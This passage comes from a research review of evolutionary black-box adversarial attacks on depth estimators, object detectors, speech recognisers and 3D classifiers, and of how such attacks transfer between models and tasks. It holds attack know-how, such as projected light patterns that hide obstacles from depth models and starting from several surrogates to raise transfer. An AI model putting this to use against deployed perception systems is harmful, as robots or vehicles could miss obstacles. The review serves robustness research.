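The mean m is the pattern on which the search is currently centred, σ is the overall step size, and C describes how widely each variable varies. After each generation, the algorithm moves m towards the better candidates and adjusts σ and C. Ordinary CMA-ES also estimates how every pair of variables should change together, so with 3,000 variables, C would hold about 4.5 million different values. The separable version ("sep") leaves out the pairs and keeps only 3,000 values.

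Kusakabe and colleagues credit the better result of sep-CMA-ES to the freer encoding it allows, which has a variable for each colour channel of each pixel instead of a few shared blocks. That is plausible, but several other differences also favoured sep-CMA-ES.

Perturbation size may be the most important of these. The paper does not specify the objectives for the MOEA/D run, but the algorithm needs at least two, so it probably still minimised size. In that case it used some of its 28 places for faint patterns, while sep-CMA-ES could use as much light as the projector supplied. Kusakabe and colleagues concede that the resulting patterns are plainly visible. A search free to use bright patterns should cause larger errors than one that has to keep them faint, even if the two algorithms are equally good.

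The population size also suited sep-CMA-ES. Kusakabe and colleagues set it with the formula 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, where n is the number of variables and the brackets mean rounding down. A small population is enough for sep-CMA-ES because its distribution retains information from earlier generations. MOEA/D has to cover a whole front, and 28 solutions are few for that. If the neighbourhood size was still ten, as in the 2024 paper, each neighbourhood contained more than a third of the population.

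MOEA/D and sep-CMA-ES may have tested different numbers of projections despite running for the same number of generations. The MOEA/D settings in the 2024 paper match those of Suzuki and colleagues, whose version works on only a fifth of the population in each generation. If the 2025 comparison used that version too, MOEA/D tested about 5,000 candidates and sep-CMA-ES tested 25,200.

A more informative experiment would run both algorithms with both encodings, count the projections, and compare patterns of equal brightness. The existing experiment shows that the complete new design worked better than the older one on this locker. This is consistent with the Delft tests on image classifiers, where single-objective search did better, but it does not establish that the second objective caused MOEA/D's weaker result.

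### Low objects and a newer depth model

Tests on the gas stove and the sofa revisited the earlier difficulty with low objects. Only an armrest of the sofa, which the pattern did not cover, remained in the depth map. The results show that a low height doesn't protect an object from the attack. The real projections, the freer encoding and the unrestricted brightness could all have contributed, but it is unclear which made the difference because Kusakabe and colleagues do not report an MOEA/D search on either object.

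For the last experiment, they ran a new search against the small version of Depth Anything v2, which they describe as a state-of-the-art depth model. Without the projected pattern, the model correctly placed the locker in front of a small shelf to its right. With the pattern, the model estimated that the locker was as far away as the wall, except at the edges.

The presence rate of 0.312 means that, on average, 31.2 per cent of the locker's original depth difference from the background remained. Judging by the description, most of the remaining difference was at the edges, which might be enough for a robot to detect an obstacle.

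The value is also hard to compare with presence rates for the older model, which estimates depth in metres. The standard versions of Depth Anything v2 return relative inverse depth, which is larger for closer objects, while other versions return metres. Kusakabe and colleagues do not specify which kind they used. If the locker is 2 metres away and the wall 3 metres, a presence rate of 0.312 in inverse depth corresponds to an estimated locker distance of about 2.6 metres, or a presence rate of about 0.4 in metres. The search against Depth Anything v2 also used more than twice as many projections as the other searches, so the experiments can't show which of the two models is more robust.

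None of the four experiments includes plain white light as a control. Each sep-CMA-ES search starts with every colour value at its maximum, which projects white light over the whole surface. That alone might hide some of the texture and edges that a depth model relies on. If the light is strong enough to overexpose the photograph, surface details are lost, and even a better model would have less information about the object's distance. A depth map of the locker under plain white light would show how much the designed pattern adds to the effect.

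### From a model room to a moving robot

The 2025 paper's results all come from a static 1:12 scale model and a fixed camera. The experiments used no robot or vehicle, so they do not show whether one would have hit the locker.

The small scale affects the lighting more than the depth measure. The presence rate is a ratio, so it does not depend on whether the locker is 15 centimetres or 1.8 metres tall. But a full-size locker has 144 times the surface area of a 1:12 model, so lighting it equally brightly takes 144 times as much light. Daylight would make the pattern even fainter relative to its surroundings.

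A moving camera would also see the object from changing distances and angles. The search evaluated each pattern from only one position, so it did not favor patterns that also work from others. Ishida and Ono addressed a similar problem in sound by testing each noise at nine lags. Testing each light pattern from nine camera positions would raise the first experiment's 25,200 evaluations to 226,800, which would take about 63 hours at one per second.

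*Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (2022) reports field tests with a real vehicle on three driving routes, using patches instead of projected light. The attack caused a mean depth error of more than 6 metres and reduced the rate at which a 3D object detector found the target from 90.70 to 5.16 per cent over continuous video frames. Because a projector cannot darken a surface as a patch can, these figures do not predict how well a projected pattern would work on the road. Unlike the model-room tests, the field tests do measure whether the error persists as the camera moves and whether a system that depends on the depth map then misses the object.

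## What transfers between models, tasks and modalities

When Kusakabe and colleagues moved from an older depth model to Depth Anything v2, they ran a new search with 54,400 projections. This shows that their method works on a second model, but they do not report whether the light pattern from the first search also fooled that model. Researchers use the word "transfer" both when a method works on a new model and when the same altered input does. They also use it when an input altered to fool a model at one task, such as naming objects, harms a model that does another, such as estimating depth.

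Method transfer is useful to a tester who is allowed to query a new model and wants to know whether an existing attack design is worth adapting. Example transfer helps an attacker who cannot query the target. Cross-task transfer is a concern for anyone who runs several models on the same camera image and expects one to catch another's mistakes.

The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses "transfer" only for adversarial examples. It distinguishes transfer to a different architecture, to a model trained on different data, and to a different task. It treats high transferability as a sign that an attack exploits a fundamental weakness rather than a quirk of one model. That inference holds only if random noise of the same strength degrades performance much less, since a strong enough disturbance will degrade any model's performance.

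### The same method with new queries

After speech, images and depth, two studies from 2022 extended multi-objective evolutionary attacks to object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022), in *Butterfly Effect Attack*, used NSGA-II to look for small changes in one part of a street scene that cause errors in another. They had to replace the classifier's confidence, because a detector returns a list of boxes whose length can change. For every box B in the original output, their objective finds the box B′ of the same class in the new output that overlaps it most, and averages the overlaps:

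f₁ = mean over B of max over B′ of IoU(B, B′)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a detector originally finds two cars. If one box stays the same and the other shrinks until its IoU with the original box is 0.6, the objective is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. If the detector no longer finds the second car, the objective is 0.5.

The formula only covers the original boxes, so detecting a pedestrian where there is none doesn't change its value. Doan and colleagues wanted to cause such ghost objects and did find some, but the search did not reward them. Their other objectives are the L2 norm of the perturbation and its distance from the detected objects, which the search maximises.

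They attacked 25 versions of YOLOv5, a convolutional detector, and 25 of DETR, which uses a transformer, a type of network that can directly relate any two regions of a picture. The versions of each detector differ only in the random numbers used in training. Each model was tested on 16 pictures, which gives 800 combinations of model and picture. That is far more than in the depth study, but it covers only two architectures. In these tests the search could change only the right half of a picture, and they looked for errors on the left. DETR was easier to disturb than YOLOv5. Some small perturbations reduced the average overlap to about 0.6.

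*A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022) redesigns the objectives differently, rewarding both the loss of correct boxes and the appearance of false ones. Attacking an object's box often fails to hide the object, because the detector proposes another, slightly different box for it. Both objectives measure damage, while a fixed limit controls the perturbation size. The method adds the two objectives with equal weights, so it does not produce a Pareto front, although the paper describes the problem in Pareto terms. Because there are more than two million variables, the researchers had to restrict the search to small windows of the image and divide these further.

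Their attack lowered the average score of six detectors more than PRFA, an earlier query-only attack, did. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which is 1 for a perfect detector. It fell from 0.61 to 0.28 on the most resistant detector and from 0.54 to 0.04 on the least resistant. The abstract's claim that the method reduces queries "by about 1000 times" is misleading, because the average fell by about 1,000 queries, from roughly 3,550 to 2,540, or less than 30 per cent.

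*Generating Adversarial Examples for 3D Point Clouds Using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Takahashi, Zhang and Yu, 2024) attacks models that classify 3D shapes. A point cloud is a list of positions in space, such as a laser scanner produces. It has no pixel grid, so image attacks that assign patterns to square blocks don't carry over directly. The attack varies the number of altered points at random and uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust how strongly to alter them. The main version has one objective, and an extension optimises perturbation size and attack effectiveness together. The abstract reports a higher success rate than "other classic algorithms" on the ModelNet40 collection of shapes, but it gives no figures and doesn't state whether the second objective helped.

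| Move to a new input or task | What stayed | What the researchers redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Images to spoken commands (Ishida and Ono) | Confidence objectives, MOEA/D | Delays instead of rotations, MFCC distance instead of a pixel norm |
| Images to depth (Daimo and colleagues) | MOEA/D, shared block patterns | Error against a target depth map, changes only on one object |
| Images to object detection (Doan and colleagues) | NSGA-II, L2 norm | Error based on overlapping boxes, a third objective for distance |
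| Images to object detection (Liang and colleagues) | Genetic algorithm | Two kinds of detection error, search in small windows, starting population from surrogates |
| Images to 3D shapes (Takahashi and colleagues) | Trade-off between size and effectiveness | Altered points instead of altered pixels |

These redesigns are fairly good evidence that researchers can adapt the general approach, but much weaker evidence that a particular design will work on a new model without changes.

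The object detection and point cloud studies also matter because they come from outside Ono's group at Kagoshima University. In the group's own work, choices it makes by habit, such as MOEA/D with shared settings, could look like general features of the method. Nobody outside the group appears to have repeated its depth experiments.

Published successes also give too favourable a picture of how well the approach transfers, because failed attempts are less likely to be published. The papers report some partial failures, such as the dining table and the third car in the depth study. Reif and colleagues published a largely unsuccessful attack on Whisper, but it merged its two goals into one score rather than keeping them separate. None of the multi-objective studies reports that the approach failed throughout a new modality, and the number of unpublished attempts is unknown.

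### The same example on another model

Khare and colleagues ran the only multi-objective speech study that directly tested whether examples transfer between models. They submitted the untargeted examples they had made for DeepSpeech to Kaldi, and those they had made for Kaldi to DeepSpeech. The numbers are again probably wrong words per clip. The last column gives the results of both search algorithms.

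| Recogniser | Unaltered clips | Examples made for the other recogniser | Examples made for this recogniser (MOGA, NSGA-II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.9, 4.68 |
| DeepSpeech | 0.5 | 3.6 | 5.4, 3.7 |

The swapped examples added 0.9 errors on Kaldi, 24 to 31 per cent of what a direct attack added. On DeepSpeech, the examples fitted to Kaldi added 3.1 errors, which is 63 per cent of what a direct attack added with MOGA and 97 per cent with NSGA-II.

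Khare and colleagues conclude that the two recognisers share some weaknesses and that each has some of its own. But the figures would look much the same if DeepSpeech simply handled noise badly. Only a test with random noise of the same strength could distinguish these explanations, and their study doesn't include one. For example, if random noise alone raised DeepSpeech's errors to 3.0, only 0.6 of the 3.1 extra errors would be due to the search on Kaldi.

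Part of the asymmetry may also come from the loudness of the noise. The examples made for Kaldi had a correlation of 0.97 with the original sound, and those made for DeepSpeech 0.98. If the noise was unrelated to the speech, it had about 6 per cent of the speech's energy in the Kaldi examples and 4 per cent in the DeepSpeech ones. DeepSpeech would then have received the louder noise when the examples were swapped. The correlations are rounded, so the difference could be smaller or larger.

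The swap covers only untargeted examples. An attacker who wants a particular command would need the second recogniser to produce the same wrong text as the first, a far stricter condition than making an extra error or two.

Wong and colleagues used gradients to make perturbations that shift the predicted depth of a whole scene by a few per cent, then tested them on other depth models. Perturbations made for Monodepth or Monodepth2 did not work on PackNet, which has a different architecture, and those made for PackNet did not work on either Monodepth model. Between the two Monodepth models, which have similar architectures and training objectives, transfer weakened as the permitted perturbation grew. Wong and colleagues suggest that larger perturbations fit the peculiarities of one model more closely.

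This is compatible with the speech result because the two studies measured success differently. Wong and colleagues measured how close the second model's output came to the target depth map, so a perturbation that disrupted its estimates without moving them towards the target would count as a failure. Khare and colleagues counted every additional error as a success.

The lack of transfer protects only against attackers who have to rely on a different model. Wong and colleagues take some comfort from it and write that "we are safe for now", but an attacker who can query the target does not need a surrogate. Daimo and colleagues made most of two cars vanish from Monodepth2's depth maps by querying it directly.

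One perturbation can also fool several models if the search includes all of them. Wong and colleagues optimised a single perturbation for both Monodepth models, and at every size limit it worked on each model as well as one made for that model alone. Adding the two separate perturbations together worked nearly as well at the smallest limit, but less well at larger ones. The two models therefore share a weakness that separate attacks on each had missed, though a third model may not share it.

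Doan and colleagues did something similar with an evolutionary search, averaging the objectives over up to 16 detectors. They report, without giving numbers, that the attack also works on such groups. Each candidate needs one query per model, so 100 generations of 101 candidates take about 160,000 queries for one picture with 16 detectors. The average can also look good even if the perturbation does not fool a few of the detectors at all. They could have tested transfer to unseen models with few extra queries by submitting each finished perturbation to the other 24 versions of the same detector, but they do not report doing so.

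The attack by Liang and colleagues starts with example transfer. They make perturbations using gradients from their own detectors, then improve them with a genetic algorithm that queries the target. Their tests on two targets, GFL and YOLOX, show how much the match between models matters. GFL's backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the picture) is derived from a common design called ResNet, while YOLOX has its own backbone. The table gives each detector's mAP after an attack, so lower is better for the attacker.

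| Attack | GFL | YOLOX |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| PRFA | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| PRFA, start from a ResNet surrogate | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Genetic algorithm, start from a ResNet surrogate | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Genetic algorithm, start from two different surrogates | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The ResNet surrogate helped PRFA a great deal against GFL but made no difference against YOLOX. Adding a second surrogate with a different type of backbone helped against both, and on GFL it cut the average number of queries from 3,037 to 1,838. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would therefore do better to start from several surrogates with different backbones than from one.

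Average results like these are a poor guide to any one example. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), Katzir and Elovici found in 2021 that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given example will fool an unseen model. An average success rate of 60 per cent may be too uncertain for an attacker with a single attempt, but it is ample for one who can try a hundred pictures without penalty.

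### The same example on another task

The best-known evidence for cross-task transfer comes from gradient attacks. In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) built their attack using image classifiers such as VGG16. The attack changes the picture so that the values in one of the network's middle layers become more alike, which they compare to lowering a photograph's contrast until the objects in it can no longer be made out. It does not try to lower the score of the correct class, so it needs no label and no measure of error for the task. They reason that early layers detect simple features, such as edges, which many vision models need whatever their task.

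The altered images were then submitted to other models without further adjustment. Across 30 combinations of classifier, detector and dataset, the detectors' average score was 12.8 out of 100 after this attack and 16.7 after the best competing one. For segmentation models, the averages were 20.0 and 25.9. The competing attacks target only a classifier's decision, but they also considerably degraded the performance of detectors and segmentation models.

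Lu and colleagues also tested the 2019 versions of four Google Cloud Vision services, with 100 pictures each. They took each service's output on the original picture as correct, so an unaltered picture scores 100. The table shows the scores for adversarial examples made on VGG16.

| Service | Standard gradient attack with momentum | Dispersion reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the picture | 41 | 23 |
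| Finding objects | 42.6 | 32.9 |
| Recognising explicit content | 62 | 35 |
| Reading words | 15.9 | 4.1 |

These are large effects on black-box models, but three details restrict what we can conclude from them. The attack could change every colour value by up to 16 levels out of 255, which is a fairly loose limit. The comparisons do not include random noise of that strength, so some of the damage, especially to small printed words, may not depend on the attack's design. The settings also mattered about as much as dispersion reduction, the new method. On one detector, a standard attack left a score of 9.7 with 20 small steps and 4.9 with 100 larger ones, and dispersion reduction lowered it to 2.5.

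A newer study, *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), found much less transfer, even between closely related models. It attacked CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, and DenseCLIP, an object detector that other researchers had built by training CLIP further. Both used the same type of backbone. The study scored detection by mAP out of 100, and retrieval by the percentage of searches in which the first result was correct.

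| Perturbation made for | Detection score | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.0 | 46.24 |
| Retrieval with CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1 |
| Detection with DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.08 |
| Both at once | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| Detection first, then retrieval | 5.1 | 0.24 |

Each attack ruined performance on the task it was made for but had little effect on the other. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that examples from fine-grained tasks such as detection often transfer better, but in these results they transferred less well. The detection examples lowered the retrieval score by 9 per cent, while the retrieval examples lowered the detection score by about 15 per cent.

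The last row is their own method, which harms both tasks, but it uses gradients from both models, so the result doesn't show transfer to an unseen task. Like the perturbation that Wong and colleagues fitted to two depth models, it shows that the models share a weakness, but it doesn't show whether an attacker with only one of the models could find it.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Liu and colleagues allowed changes of 8 levels instead of 16 and ran their standard attack for 10 steps instead of 100. They also targeted the models' outputs, whereas Lu and colleagues targeted features in the middle of the network. A common origin is evidently not enough for strong transfer under the tighter limit.

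*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent physical attack, involving two more closely related tasks. A small scratch on a camera's lens or cover produces a streak when a bright light hits it. He and colleagues designed the scratch by querying a surrogate depth model, without gradients. In tests on driving scenes, depth models placed vehicles up to 32 per cent too close or 36 per cent too far away. He and colleagues report that the shift also extends to models that detect objects in three dimensions from a single image. These models also have to judge distance from the picture, so this transfer is less surprising than transfer from naming objects to reading text. He and colleagues do not describe their search as multi-objective.

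None of the multi-objective evolutionary studies described here has measured cross-task transfer. Liang and colleagues come closest, with a few pictures in which their perturbations disturb both a detector and a segmentation model. They conclude that the attack works on both, but give no scores for segmentation. Their search also began with gradient-based perturbations, so even a measured effect might come from those rather than from the evolutionary search.

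An adversarial recording made for a speech model cannot be tested on a depth model, which does not accept audio, so the speech and depth attacks share only their method. Examples can transfer between modalities only in models that accept both kinds of input or connect them internally, as CLIP connects pictures with text. According to the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), attacks on such models often transfer poorly because they do not take enough account of how the modalities interact.

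### An experiment that would test all three

A single study could measure transfer between models, tasks and modalities separately. It would need five tasks: speech recognition, 3D shape classification, and three tasks on the same indoor photographs (room classification, furniture detection and depth estimation). With two models of different architectures for each task, researchers could test transfer between models for every task and transfer between tasks on the photographs.

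The test would use 200 inputs per task, drawn at random from data the models had not seen in training. If half of the attacks on a model succeeded, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Every attack would use NSGA-II with the same limit of 10,000 queries. The encoding has to differ between sound, pictures and shapes, but the number of variables could be the same. Each encoding should get the same number of trial runs on other inputs before the test begins.

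Success needs a common scale. One possibility is to compare the model's error under attack with the error of an output that ignores the input:

D = (error under attack − error without attack) / (error of the uninformed output − error without attack)

For speech, the uninformed output could be an empty transcript, and for depth, the average depth map of the collection. Suppose an attack raises a recogniser's word error rate from 20 to 60 per cent. An empty transcript has a rate of 100 per cent, so D = 40/80 = 0.5. If another attack raises a depth model's error from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, and the average map has an error of 2.5 metres, D is also 0.5, because both attacks have raised the error halfway to that of the uninformed output.

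Perturbation size also needs a common scale, because MFCC distance and the L2 norm are not measured in the same units. The researchers could give people an original and an altered input and ask which is which. The perturbation size at which people answer correctly 75 per cent of the time would be defined as 1 in every modality.

Three controls would use the same encoding:

- Random noise at the same size shows how much damage needs no search at all.
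- The best of 10,000 random perturbations shows whether evolution finds more than luck does with the same number of queries.
- A single-objective search, run five times with 2,000 queries under five different size limits, shows whether a multi-objective search produces a better trade-off for the same total cost.

To test example transfer, the researchers would submit each finished front to every other model that accepts the same kind of input. This takes one query per candidate and model, and would show whether transfer grows or shrinks with perturbation size, which Wong and colleagues could examine only by repeating their attack under several limits. The share of the damage that carries over is

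T = (D of the transferred example − D of random noise) / (D of the direct attack − D of random noise).

The speech swap shows why the noise term matters. Raw error counts can replace D here because the scaling cancels out within one model. MOGA's direct attack on DeepSpeech results in 5.4 errors. T is then 0.63 if random noise is harmless and leaves 0.5 errors, but (3.6 − 3.0)/(5.4 − 3.0) = 0.25 if random noise alone causes 3.0. The ratio becomes unstable when the direct attack barely beats noise, so researchers should also report the values used to calculate it.

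The study would need a manageable amount of computation. Testing two models for each of five tasks, with 200 inputs per model and 10,000 queries per input, would take 20 million queries for each kind of search, or 60 million for the multi-objective, single-objective and random searches together. At 100 queries per second, one computer would finish in about a week, although repeated runs would multiply this time. Two laboratories should run the study, including at least one that had no part in designing the original attacks, and they should publish the results for every task, whatever they are.

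If multi-objective search beat random search in all five tasks but single-objective search did just as well, then evolutionary search with queries would transfer and the second objective would be optional. If multi-objective search won only where models return detailed scores or depth maps, its success would depend more on the type of output than on the modality. If T stayed near zero between tasks, a system that compares the outputs of several models could catch many of these attacks, until an attacker included all of the models in the search.
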